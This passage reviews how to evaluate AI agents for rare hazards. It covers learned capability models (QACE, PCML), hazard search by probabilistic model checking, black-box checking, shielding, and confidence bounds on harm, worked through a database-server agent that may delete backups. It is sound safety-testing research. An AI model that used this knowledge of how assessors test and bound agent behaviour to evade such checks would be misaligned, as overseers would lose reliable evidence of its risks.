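PCML stops early only after 20 uninformative queries in a row, which offers some protection against missing rare effects. With 25 runs per query and up to 20 capabilities per run, those queries could use capabilities up to 10,000 times. Spread evenly over the server's 16 combinations of abstract state and capability, that would be 625 uses each, and the chance of missing an effect that occurs 1% of the time in any one combination would be about 0.2%. But PCML doesn't spread its tests evenly, and each additional predicate doubles the number of abstract states. Ten predicates and two capabilities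 give 2,048 combinations. If the agent could reach all of them, each would get about five uses on average, and with that many uses a 1% effect would be missed in a given combination 95% of the time.

Other evaluations of AI systems share this difficulty. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current evaluations easily show that an AI system can do something but rarely provide statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot. For a capability model, that evidence has to come from confidence bounds, which neither QACE nor PCML calculates.

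### Do the two models bracket the truth?

Bramblett and colleagues describe the pessimistic and optimistic models as lower and upper bounds among all models that are complete with respect to the data. If this were right, an assessor could search the optimistic model for hazards and treat the result as the worst case that the data permit.

The claim about the lower bound is correct, because a complete model must allow every recorded transition and the pessimistic model allows only those.

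The claim about the upper bound does not hold. A counterexample is the optimistic model of the server agent with one added outcome, in which migration deletes the backup with a probability of 0.1%. This new model is complete because it still allows every recorded transition, but it also allows an outcome that the optimistic model does not. The data give little reason to reject it. In the earlier example, the agent had migrated the database 40 times with free space, a backup and intact data, and an outcome this rare would be absent from 40 runs 96% of the time. The new model is also a counterexample to Theorem 5, because it remains complete when the pessimistic and optimistic models agree.

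The optimistic model can also rule out an effect that the agent has already shown elsewhere. In the example, it ruled out damage to the data after two harmless migrations without a backup. A model in which migration can do damage with or without a backup would fit the observations just as well, and in this case it would be the correct one.

The two models do bracket a narrower class. In this class, a model must predict exactly the observed effects in any state where the agent has tried a capability. In other states, it may predict only effects that the same capability has had elsewhere. The requirement about tried states again assumes that the tests have shown everything the agent can do there. A more cautious search for hazards would treat every known effect of a capability as possible in every state until many runs had failed to produce it. After two harmless migrations, the assessor would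 then still list damage as a possible effect of migrating without a backup. The list would still omit effects that the agent had never shown in any state.

The bracket also covers only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. If the agent deletes the backup in 4 of 50 runs from one state, and that state has its own rule, both models assign the deletion a probability of 8%. Their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is precise, because both models derive it from the same 50 runs.

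### Measuring the error

Both research groups measure accuracy by variational distance, the average gap between the outcome probabilities given by the learned model and by the agent. Bramblett and colleagues calculate it as

VD = (1 / |T|) · Σ | P_agent(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c) |

The agent's true probabilities are unavailable, so they are estimated from a separate test set of a thousand episodes, each with 10 to 30 capabilities in sequence. The same sequences are then run through the learned model, with outcomes sampled at random from it. T is the set of distinct transitions that occur in either the test set or the model's samples, |T| is its size, and the probabilities are the observed frequencies.

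The measure takes no account of harm. Suppose that two learned models describe "free space" from a full disk with a backup and intact data:

| Outcome | Agent | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| frees the space | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| frees the space and deletes the backup | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| no change | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Each model is wrong by 0.08 on two outcomes and right on the third, so each has a variational distance of 0.16 / 3, or about 0.053. Model B overestimates how often the agent does nothing, while Model A omits the deleted backup, which is the first step towards the hazard. Omitting an outcome adds at most twice its probability to the total error, so a model can leave out a rare accident and still have a distance close to zero.

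Verma and colleagues use a similar average, taken over transitions sampled from the agent's true model. To compare QACE with another algorithm, whose rules did not fit that formula, they used an approximation. They drew one outcome from the learned model for each test transition and counted how often it differed from the agent's. Even a perfect model would not score zero on this measure if the agent's behaviour were random. For example, the café robot's attempt to pick up an item has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent draws match with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so a perfect model would appear wrong 46% of the time. Such scores are meaningful only when compared with one another or with the true model's score.

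### Accuracy in experiments

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first-responder robot and an elevator controller. The smallest problem had 4 predicates and 2 capabilities, and the largest had 13 predicates and 10 capabilities. QACE learned from one small problem with at most seven objects, and they then tested the model on problems with twice as many objects. They ran each method 30 times per domain, with a four-hour limit.

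The exact variational distance was approximately zero for all five agents. QACE was compared with GLIB, an exploration algorithm that sets goals and learns from trying to reach them, on every agent except the café robot, whose planning software was incompatible with GLIB. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that the stronger version of GLIB used to reach its best accuracy. QACE was also much faster on three of the four agents, while GLIB was slightly faster on the warehouse robot.

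These results support the claim that well-chosen queries save tests, but they are weaker evidence about rare harm. Four of the agents came from standard planning problems whose rules the researchers already had in PPDDL or a closely related notation, so QACE started with predicates that could express the agents' true behaviour. Important effects could also be common. In the published description of the driving agent, a move causes a flat tyre 80% of the time, so the chance of missing that effect in five runs is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

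Bramblett and colleagues tested PCML on harder subjects, including three agents built on language models, a game player trained by reinforcement learning, and LAO*, a classical planning algorithm for problems with uncertain outcomes. One of the language-model agents chose its moves from pictures of the blocks. They repeated the learning ten times for most problems and five times for the grid, the robot arm and the cooking game. The baseline used the same learning procedure as PCML but executed random sequences of 30 capabilities instead of searching for informative ones.

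| Agent | Environment | PCML compared with random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MiniGrid, a grid with keys and doors | variational distance about 60% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SayCan, a simulated robot arm | variational distance about 20% lower |
| Phi-4-multimodal | toy blocks shown as images | early lead, then no further improvement |
| Trained game player | Overcooked, a cooking game | variational distance about 60% lower |
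| LAO* planner | Blocksworld, a world of toy blocks | random exploration needed 19 times as many executions for equal accuracy |
| LAO* planner | elevators with uncertain effects | early lead, then no further improvement |

The MiniGrid and SayCan figures are for PCML-S, and the Overcooked figure is for PCML-E. The search helped most when only a particular sequence of steps led to an informative state. In a first-responder problem, random exploration missed several such sequences and ended with a variational distance above 0.6, while PCML consistently found them. The search helped less when the agent behaved erratically, because a planned sequence is of little use if the agent rarely follows it.

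A percentage improvement over random exploration does not show that a model is accurate. Cutting error from 0.50 to 0.20 is a 60% reduction, as is cutting it from 0.050 to 0.020, but an assessor would judge the two final models very differently. Bramblett and colleagues say that where PCML stopped improving, it had found every transition the agent could generate. They may be right, but the error would also stop falling if the remaining transitions were too rare to appear in either the learning data or the test set.

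The evaluation also leaves out some of the behaviour that matters most for safety. Before measuring accuracy, Bramblett and colleagues removed every rule that failed to achieve its intent and every capability they had never seen succeed, so that they could concentrate on what the agents could achieve. Suppose the server agent never frees space when it starts from a full disk with no backup, but damages the data in 10% of its attempts. The rule for that state describes only failures, so the evaluation would drop it, even though it includes the damage. The grid agent's failure to fetch a key when it started nearby seems to fall under a rule of this kind. Failures remain in the evaluation if they share a rule with some successes, as the robot arm's did when it tried to put the green block on the yellow one. The accuracy results therefore provide little evidence about states in which an agent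 only fails, and an assessor looking for harm should keep those rules and test them separately.

No published work appears to test QACE or PCML on a current frontier agent. In June 2026 the work by Bramblett and colleagues was still a preprint, and its experiments used small language models released in 2024 and 2025. It isn't clear whether PCML would do better or worse on a stronger agent. A more reliable agent would follow the planned sequences more often, which should make the search more effective. But its harmful effects might also be rarer, and detecting an effect that occurs once in a thousand runs takes about ten times as many tests as detecting one that occurs once in a hundred. Each test might also take longer. A full-length query involves 25 × 20 = 500 uses of a capability, so at one minute per use it would take more than eight hours.

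## How hazardous capabilities are found in the model

Bramblett and colleagues found side effects by reading the learned rules. For example, the grid agent opened a door unnecessarily, and the robot arm often picked up a whole tower. Each of these side effects involves a single capability, so it can be seen in that capability's rules. They suggest that the models could support methods for reducing side effects, but they do not define a hazard or search for sequences of capabilities that end in one.

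An assessor who reads capabilities one at a time will miss dangers that arise only when they are combined. The open door did no harm in the grid, but it might if a later task relied on the door being shut. A careful reader could check the server agent's two capabilities by hand, but 20 capabilities form 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, each with many possible starting states, so the assessor needs a program to search them.

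### The search procedure

Such a program can combine two established techniques. Black-box checking tests software through a model learned from its behaviour, and probabilistic model checking calculates exact probabilities from a model. Applied to a capability model, they give this procedure:

1. Write the hazard as a formula over the predicates.
2. List every rule with an outcome that can make the formula true, and the states in which it would do so.
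3. Search for sequences of capabilities that lead from a realistic starting state to the hazard, and rank them by probability.
4. Run the highest-ranked sequence on the agent in the simulator.
5. Add the results to the data, rebuild the model and search again.

For the database server, the formula is

¬data-intact ∧ ¬backup-exists

An outcome can make this true by damaging the data when there is no backup, or by removing the backup when the data is already damaged. So the list contains migration without a backup, and also "free space" when the disk is full, a backup exists and the data is damaged. The second entry is easy to overlook, but an administrator whose database has just failed might well ask for more disk space before restoring it. If the agent deletes the backup as often as it does when the data is intact, this request destroys the last good copy 8% of the time.

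### Calculating the highest probability of harm

To rank the sequences, let H be the set of hazard states, and let V(s, k) be the highest probability of entering H within k uses of capabilities, starting from state s. Then

V(s, k) = 1 if s is in H

V(s, 0) = 0 if s is not in H

V(s, k) = max over c of Σ P(s′ | s, c) · V(s′, k − 1) otherwise

For each capability c, the calculation multiplies the value of every possible next state s′ by the probability of reaching it, adds the results, and keeps the capability with the largest total. With one use left, a server with free space, intact data and no backup has a value of 0.05, because migration may damage the data. With two uses left, a full disk with a backup and intact data has a value of 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.004.

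The table continues the calculation on the assumptions that every migration from free space carries the same 5% risk, that "free space" does nothing when there is already room, and that damaged data does not change how often the agent deletes the backup.

| Starting state | 1 use | 2 uses | 3 uses | 10 uses | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full disk, backup, data intact | 0 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
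| free space, no backup, data intact | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 100% |
| full disk, backup, data damaged | 8% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

The probability of damage depends heavily on k, the number of uses allowed. An agent that keeps migrating a database without a backup will eventually damage it, so the probability without a limit is 100%. An assessor should choose a limit that matches how long the agent will work before someone checks the server. If there is no natural limit, the program can increase k until the values stop changing. It must start with every value outside the hazard at zero, because the equation without k has false solutions, such as setting every value to 1.

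These figures are for the worst-case sequence of requests, where each request can be chosen based on the state the previous one left. The accident rate in ordinary use also depends on how often administrators make each request, so these figures do not predict it.

The search results also depend on which starting states the assessor chooses. The model records only what follows a request to the agent, so nothing in it fills the disk, whereas a real disk can fill up without any request. A migration could damage the data while a backup exists, the disk could fill over the following weeks, and a request for space could then delete the backup. The search will find that last step only if the assessor includes a full disk with damaged data among the starting states.

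Standard tools such as Storm efficiently compute these probabilities for every reachable state, as Gross and Spieker (2026) point out in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. They used the exact answers to grade language models on questions such as which action was best or which of two states was safer. Across seven small environments, an open-weight reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model passed 70%. Larger models may well do better, but an assessor who asks a language model to find dangers in the rules should still run the calculation.

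### What to include in the search

PCML builds its list of intents from changes it has observed. Once the agent has deleted a backup, "make *backup-exists* false" becomes a candidate intent, and once it has damaged the data, so does damaging the data. A search over all capabilities would then find that asking the agent to delete the backup and damage the data is dangerous, which is true but useless to an assessor worried about accidents. That assessor should leave out intents that no legitimate user would have, while one worried about sabotage should keep them in, although the agent may refuse such requests.

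In their experiments, Bramblett and colleagues used only intents with a single condition, such as *space-free*. Their definition also allows combined intents, so an administrator could ask for free space with the backup still in place. The model of "free space" does not describe how the agent would respond to this request, so the assessor has to test it as a separate capability. Doing so is worthwhile because the more careful request might remove the problem.

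The search should use the optimistic model. If the agent has never attempted a migration without a backup, the pessimistic model gives zero probability to the accident in which the agent frees space and then migrates. A search with the optimistic model returns that sequence before any test has shown the accident.

Several optimistic rules can apply to the same untried state. Here, one rule gives migration a 5% chance of damaging the data and another gives it no chance. The search should use the more harmful rule, which means it should maximise over the applicable rules too.

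### How much testing the model saves

How many runs does it take to see an accident at least once? For an event with probability *p* and a desired confidence *c*, the number is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a group in Graz, uses this formula to decide how often to repeat each action when exploring a game. For the server, with a confidence of 95%, it gives:

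| Event | Probability per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| the agent deletes the backup while freeing space | 8% | 36 |
| migration damages the data | 5% | 59 |
| both happen in one full run | 0.4% | 748 |

Testing the parts separately takes 95 runs, about an eighth of the 748 needed to test the whole. This comparison slightly favours separate testing, because a 95% chance of seeing each part gives only about a 90% chance of seeing both. Raising the chance of seeing both to 95% takes 45 and 72 runs, or 117 in total, still less than a sixth of 748. The saving grows with the length of the chain. Three steps that each go wrong 5% of the time would need about 24,000 full runs, but only 3 × 59 = 177 when tested separately.

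Seeing both parts does not prove that the accident can happen. If the assessor tests migration only with a backup present, the agent may behave differently without one. The assessor can avoid this problem by saving the simulator's state when the agent first deletes a backup and starting the 59 migrations from it. Any damage in those runs is the hazard itself, so finding it requires no assumption about other states. The 0.4% figure still depends on the saved state being typical of those in which the agent has deleted a backup.

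The assessor can also use a model to prevent the accident. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) used much the same recursion to protect an agent that was learning to cross slippery grids. The program reduced the agent's recorded runs to safety-relevant facts, learned a probabilistic model from them, and calculated for each action the highest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps after it. It then blocked any action whose probability was below a set fraction of the best available action's, let the agent collect more data, and learned a new model. As the models improved, the blocks prevented more violations. With a one-step horizon and a fraction of 0.99, the same rule would block migration on a server without a backup, because migrating is 95% safe and freeing space is 100% safe.

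Their model described the grid rather than the agent's behaviour, so the case is not quite the same. But it shows that a model built from abstracted records can be accurate enough to make this kind of calculation useful.

### Black-box checking

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) introduced the loop of learning a model, searching it for a violation and trying the result on the real system in *Black Box Checking*. They had in mind software such as telephone switches, which a customer may need to test without seeing the design. Their method keeps a provisional model of the system and a description of the forbidden behaviour in the same form. A program searches for a sequence of inputs that leads to forbidden behaviour in the model. If it finds one, the tester tries it on the real system.

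If the system follows the forbidden sequence found in the model, the tester has found a real fault. If it does not, the model was wrong at some step, and the learning algorithm uses that step to correct it. When the search finds no forbidden sequence, the tester compares the model with the system until the two disagree or the tester has ruled out every system up to a chosen size that behaves differently from the model.

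Peled and colleagues argued that learning the whole system before looking for faults could waste a lot of effort. In *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) report that most later users of the method still searched only the finished model. They ran the first systematic comparison, using 77 models of real communication protocols and controllers with 310 known violations in total, and repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds. Searching every provisional model found an average of 278 violations per repetition.

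For 118 of the violations, the learning algorithm could also learn the complete system. In those cases, searching for violations during learning took on average 3% of the queries needed to learn the full system. A rough model was often enough to find a violation. One controller had 3,966 states, but provisional models with about 14 states showed that 5 of its 17 properties were false.

The method saved few queries when there was no violation to find. For systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, it used on average 92% of the queries that full learning required before it could finish. An assessor can therefore expect early searches to reveal hazards sooner, but not to greatly reduce the number of queries needed for a clean result.

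Pellen and colleagues also checked every test run for violations while it was running, whatever its purpose. This cut the number of queries per violation to 79% of what it had been, on average. An assessor using PCML could do the same by checking every state in every recorded run against the hazard formula, including the intermediate states that PCML's own data leaves out.

All the systems in that comparison were deterministic, and the researchers simulated them from models that others had learned earlier. AI agents are harder to test because the tester has to repeat each query many times to see the possible outcomes, so the 3% figure may not apply to them.

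### Adding chance to the loop

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extended the loop to systems whose results vary. Its method, ProbBBC, learns a probabilistic model and computes the strategy most likely to cause a specified event. It then runs that strategy on the real system many times and uses a statistical test to compare the event's observed frequency with the predicted one. If they differ, ProbBBC searches for a run that shows where the model is wrong. If they agree, it also tests random inputs before accepting the model.

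On the server, the strategy is to free space and, if the backup is gone, to migrate. The model predicts an accident in 0.4% of runs, so the assessor should expect about four in 1,000 runs. Fifteen would be strong evidence that the predicted rate is too low. Zero would also be suspicious, since the chance of that is only 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%, if the prediction is right.

An earlier method by Aichernig and Tappler chose most of its tests by following the best strategy known so far, with an occasional random input. Shijubo and colleagues found that it often got stuck on a suboptimal strategy. ProbBBC chooses tests that identify what can happen from every state. It tended to find better strategies on benchmarks from embedded and networked devices, especially when the tester could observe little of the system's state.

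A hazard search on an AI agent could get stuck in the same way. An assessor who kept testing "free space, then migrate" would learn more about that accident but nothing about a worse one elsewhere. It seems sensible to alternate tests of the leading hazard with PCML's ordinary queries, which target untried combinations.

### Tests on game-playing agents

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes a test of agents that had learned to play *Super Mario Bros.* by trial and error. The Graz group had a search program play the game, backing up whenever Mario died, until it found a route through the level. The places where the program backed up marked what the group called boundary states, from which Mario could still survive but at least one move could lead to certain death. The group found these states without learning a model of the agents.

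The testers then replayed the route up to each boundary state and handed control to the agent for 40 moves, ten times per state. An agent with a large set of moves died in about 38% of these tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right died in 10%. Tests that started slightly before or after the boundary exposed failures that the basic tests had missed. The search took minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken days on a cluster.

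These percentages apply only when the agent is already in danger, like the 5% risk when it migrates without a backup. They do not measure how often an agent gets into danger by itself. A capability model can also provide that probability, such as the 8% chance that the agent deletes the backup.

The choice of dangerous states is also open to criticism. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that tests near boundary states may not find every safety problem in more complex environments, and searches instead for whole episodes that end in failure. The criticism seems fair, because the Graz program looked for dangers along one successful route, and an agent that takes a different route may meet other dangers.

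Another approach is differential testing, which compares two systems in the same situation. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) first searched for crashes, then used the recorded runs to train a second agent, the challenger. Their program, DELTA, started both agents from the same states and reported every case in which the challenger earned a higher reward. Over five simulated control tasks, it found an average of 2,518 such cases per task. Most of these cases are evidence about efficiency, not harm, because a lower reward may only mean wasted energy. The comparison also assumes that neither the agent nor its environment behaves randomly.

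Bramblett and colleagues note that the principle behind their queries works for any set of competing models, not just the pessimistic and optimistic pair. After a software update, an assessor could therefore give the search one model of the old agent and one of the new, and look for a sequence of capabilities on which the two models differ. PCML-E suits this better than PCML-S, which ignores changes in how often a known outcome occurs.

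### Searching without a readable model

An assessor who only wants to find failures may not need a capability model. A program can vary the starting conditions, run the agent, and keep the variations that bring it closest to failure. This direct search is the main alternative to the methods described so far. It has the advantage that nobody has to choose predicates for the agent's behaviour, and the failures it finds are actual runs of the agent rather than predictions.

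*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) shows that an assessor can find unsafe behaviour using only a simulator. The rules of Atari games are complex and hidden inside the emulator, the program that imitates the console, so methods that need a model or an abstraction were unsuitable. The paper defines safety properties for several games and analyses agents against them using only the emulator. The best available agents reliably satisfied very few of the properties, and every agent violated several critical ones. Looking a limited number of steps ahead in the emulator and blocking unsafe moves made all the agents safer on multiple properties.

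CureFuzz, the program that He and colleagues used to search for crashes, is a more recent example of direct search. It favours unfamiliar situations, which it identifies with two neural networks. One network stays fixed, and the other learns to imitate it on the states that the agent visits. The imitation is poor in states unlike those seen before, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar situation.

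Direct search should do better than a capability model when the trigger is a detail that the predicates leave out. Suppose the server agent deletes live database files whenever their names contain the word "old". The predicate *data-intact* records the damage, but no predicate records the file name. The capability model would show the damage as a small random risk when the agent frees space, or would omit it if no test server had such a file. A search program that varied file names could find the trigger, and the assessor could then reproduce the failure every time.

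A capability model should do better when a hazard needs several steps and the predicates show progress towards it. Peled and colleagues analyse an extreme case they call a combination lock. The system reaches the bad state only after an exact sequence of inputs, and any wrong input returns it to the start. With ten capabilities and a sequence of six, a tester who cannot see the intermediate stages may need to try all 10⁶ sequences. If a predicate changed at each correct step, and the simulator could return to that point, the tester would need at most 10 × 6 = 60 trials.

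Peled and colleagues describe such locks as pathological and prove that faults in almost all randomly generated systems take far fewer tests to find. Deployed systems are not random, though, and engineers often put a series of checks in front of a dangerous operation, which can make the path to an accident resemble a lock.

The database accident is a mild version, with two steps that rarely go wrong together. A direct search that scores only the final loss of data gives no credit to a run in which the agent only deletes the backup. The assessor could add points for a missing backup, but would first have to work out half of the accident. The capability model records every change in the predicates, so the assessor does not need to know beforehand which will matter.

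No published experiment appears to compare direct search with a capability model on the same agent. The closest evidence comes from Pellen and colleagues, who compared black-box checking with random testing based on the specification. Even with ten times as many tests, random testing found only 32 of the 48 faults, and only 17 of those in every repetition, whereas black-box checking found all 48 every time. Random testing reliably found faults that took few steps to reach, but found deeper ones only occasionally. However, it was not a modern adversarial search, and the programs tested were deterministic.

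The two kinds of search can share data because both run the agent in a simulator. If a direct search finds that the agent deletes files with "old" in their names, the assessor can add a predicate for such files, translate the saved runs into the new predicates, and rebuild the capability model. The search can then look for other capabilities that create or rename files in a way that leads to the same loss. The direct search must therefore save the full environment states and the intent behind each run, not just a list of failures.

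## How the probability of harm is bounded from test data

A search of the capability model yields a route to harm and an estimate of its probability. The estimate comes from counts of test outcomes, so it may be too high or too low, and which error is worse depends on the assessor's purpose. Suppose the server agent starts 50 times from a full disk with a backup and intact data. In 45 runs it frees the space and does nothing else, in 4 it also deletes the backup, and in one it changes nothing. An administrator who relies on the agent to free space cleanly should use the lowest success rate consistent with these results, about 80% at 95% confidence. The person responsible for the backup should use the highest consistent deletion rate, about 17% at the same confidence. The observed rates, 90% and 8%, are too favourable for either purpose.

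PCML's pessimistic model predicts neither success nor damage in states where the agent has not tried a capability, so it can understate harm as well as usefulness. The optimistic model does include known damage in those states, but both models use the observed frequencies without adjustment. The assessor therefore has to calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm from the counts.

### What a clean test record shows

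The simplest case is an agent that has caused no harm in any test. If each run has probability *p* of harm, the chance that *n* independent runs are all harmless is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses a small error rate δ, usually 5%, and finds the value U at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the true probability of harm were above U, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. This makes U a 95% upper confidence bound, meaning that the method gives a value below the true probability at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of having a probability of harm below U, because that chance also depends on how dangerous the agent seemed before testing.

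If none of the 25 runs in a PCML query causes harm, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. When the number of runs, n, is large, U is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It holds because ln(1 − U) is close to −U when U is small, so U is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. The rule gives 12% for 25 runs and 0.1% for 3,000.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, apply this rule to language models that solve algebra problems. If a model never solves a problem in 128 attempts, its success rate is probably below 2.3%, and they class the problem as beyond the model. That cut-off is reasonable for judging usefulness, since few people want a solver that succeeds once in 40 attempts, but it is too high for judging harm. An agent that does damage in 2.3% of runs has a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs.

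The same reasoning works when some tests have caused harm. U is then the probability of harm at which that many harmful runs or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 with one harmful run and 6.3 with two. An assessor who wants a bound of 0.1% therefore needs 2,995 runs if all are clean, or about 4,740 if one is harmful.

These formulas require the assessor to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose an agent does damage in 5% of runs and the assessor wants 59 clean runs, which would bound the rate at 5%. A batch of 59 is clean only 4.8% of the time. But an assessor who starts a new batch after every bad one, and reports only the clean batch, has a 39% chance of getting one within ten attempts. PCML creates a subtler version of this problem because it chooses tests based on earlier results. For example, the search may stop proposing migrations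 without a backup after two of them cause no harm. The simplest remedy is to let PCML learn the model, then calculate the bounds from fresh runs, in numbers fixed beforehand. Another is to use confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid however often the assessor looks at the data and whenever testing stops. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to the kind of model used here.

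### The cost of covering every sequence

A capability model needs many bounds at once, for example one for each of 100 combinations of abstract state and capability. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, several of the 100 may well be wrong. To keep the chance of any mistake at or below 5%, the assessor can divide the error rate by 100 and calculate each bound with δ = 0.05%. With 25 clean runs per combination, this raises every bound from 11.3% to 26%.

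Getting all 100 bounds down to 0.1% takes about 7,600 clean runs per combination, or 760,000 in total. The total is large mainly because there are 100 combinations. Sharing the error rate among them multiplies the runs needed per combination by only about 2.5.

A faster alternative is to test whole episodes. The assessor draws tasks at random from a fixed distribution, such as the requests that administrators made last year, and lets the agent complete each one. If 2,995 episodes pass without harm, the probability of harm per episode is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, however many capabilities an episode involves. At one minute per use of a capability and ten uses per episode, these tests would take a single simulator 21 days, compared with 528 days for the 760,000 separate runs.

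The extra tests let the bound cover every sequence of uses. An agent can enter a hazard only through a single use of one capability in one state. If the probability of harm is below 0.1% for every combination of capability and state, then ten uses have at most about a 1% chance of causing harm, whatever requests users make and in whatever order, even if a user is trying to cause an accident.

The bound from whole episodes holds only while the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose 1% of the test episodes involved migrating an old archive. An overall harm rate of 0.1% could then mean harm in 10% of those episodes and none in the rest. If a new office starts using the agent mainly to migrate old archives, the rate of harm could rise towards 10% even though the agent hasn't changed.

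The difference in the number of runs is even larger when both methods must meet the same numerical limit. To guarantee that the probability of harm over any ten uses stays below 0.1%, the assessor needs to show that it stays below 0.01% for each combination, which takes 76,000 clean runs per combination and 7.6 million in total. Testing whole episodes seems better when requests are predictable and someone monitors whether they change. When requests are unpredictable, the assessor has to run the larger set of tests or restrict what users can ask.

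### Interval models

Bounding every combination separately is wasteful when an accident requires two unlikely steps. On the server, migrating without a backup damages the data in 5% of runs, so no amount of testing will bring the bound for that combination below 0.1%, even though the two-step accident has a probability of only 0.4%. The calculation has to include the probability that the agent reaches the dangerous state.

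An interval Markov decision process does this. It is a model in which every transition has a lower and an upper limit in place of a single probability. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) starts from the observed frequency of each outcome and adds a margin on both sides from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages:

margin = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of times the agent used the capability in that state, and γ is the error rate for the interval. The total error rate is again divided among all the transitions, so with the stated confidence the true transition probabilities all lie within their intervals.

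A program then computes the worst case using the recursion from the hazard search, but for each capability it also chooses the probabilities that make harm most likely while staying within the intervals. It gives every outcome its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous outcomes first, up to their upper limits. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) uses the same two stages, sampling and then a worst-case calculation, to design controllers for physical systems subject to random disturbances.

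Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds on rare harm because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. After 2,995 runs without harm, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 2.2%, while the exact formula gives 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million runs. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) reports that intervals designed for yes-or-no counts, such as the Wilson score interval, give significantly tighter models.

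As an example of how the intervals combine, suppose the assessor wants to bound the probability of harm from one strategy on the server, which is to ask for free space and then, if the backup has gone, ask for a migration. The 50 runs described above cover the request for space. Suppose the assessor has also run 60 migrations without a backup, 3 of which damaged the data. To be cautious, the assessor counts any outcome that is not on the list as harm. The assessor splits the 5% error rate equally among the three bounds.

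| Event | Observed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| "free space" deletes the backup | 4 of 50 | 20.3% |
| "free space" has an outcome not on the list | 0 of 50 | 7.9% |
| migration without a backup damages the data or has an outcome not on the list | 3 of 60 | 14.8% |

The upper bound for the whole strategy is 7.9% + 20.3% × 14.8%, or about 11%. The estimate from the raw frequencies is 8% × 5% = 0.4%, so the bound is 27 times as high. Most of the bound comes from outcomes that nobody has observed. Ten times as many runs with the same frequencies would lower the bound to about 1.6%.

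The assessor could instead have used the 110 runs to test the whole strategy. If none of them ended in an accident, the bound would be 2.7%. The chance of seeing no accidents is 64% if the true rate is 0.4%. Testing the parts separately finds accidents efficiently, as the search for hazards showed, but whole runs give a tighter bound for a single known strategy. An interval model is worth building when the assessor needs a bound for all strategies and can reuse each interval in every sequence that contains that step.

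Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that the probability of damage does not depend on how the agent came to delete the backup. Some evidence suggests that such products are informative. On algebra problems with two to five operations, Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 between a language model's success on whole problems and the product of its success rates on the individual operations. A strong correlation means that the product rises and falls with the true rate, but the product could still be consistently too low.

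### How small errors add up

A learned model can estimate the probabilities of single steps accurately and still be far off on the probability that a run ends in harm. For example, an agent might be in a state where each step has a 1% chance of leading to harm, a 1% chance of leading to safety, and a 98% chance of leaving it where it is. Harm and safety are equally likely, so the true probability of eventual harm is 50%. If the model estimates the three chances as 0%, 1% and 99%, each estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, but the model's probability of eventual harm is 0%. If it estimates them as 1%, 0% and 99%, the errors are just as small, but its probability of eventual harm is 100%.

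The error grows because the agent stays in the same state for 50 steps on average, and an error of 0.01 at each step adds up to 0.5. An interval model would at least show the uncertainty. If the intervals for both exits run from 0% to 2%, the probability of eventual harm could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. After 10,000 visits to the state, the intervals would narrow to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, and the probability of eventual harm would lie between about 40% and 60%.

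Limiting the number of steps limits the error. If someone checks the server after ten steps, the error in the probability of harm can't exceed ten times the error per step. In the example, the true probability of harm within ten steps is 9.1%. The faulty model still gives 0%, but its error is much smaller than before. An assessor who can arrange regular checks therefore gets a better bound from the same data.

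Bounding the probability of harm over unlimited time requires some knowledge that test runs alone can't provide. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an algorithm that bounds the probability of ever reaching a chosen state when the transition probabilities are unknown. The algorithm needs either a lower limit on the smallest transition probability or a complete map of which transitions are possible. It often gives reasonably precise results within minutes, whereas earlier methods with such guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states.

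Engineers who built a system may know one of these, but the assessor of a black-box agent usually knows neither. The assessor also can't assume that no outcome is rarer than 1%, because the purpose of the test is to rule out accidents that happen as rarely as once in a thousand runs. If that assumption did hold, 299 runs would be enough to give any particular outcome at least a 95% chance of appearing.

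### ProbGuard

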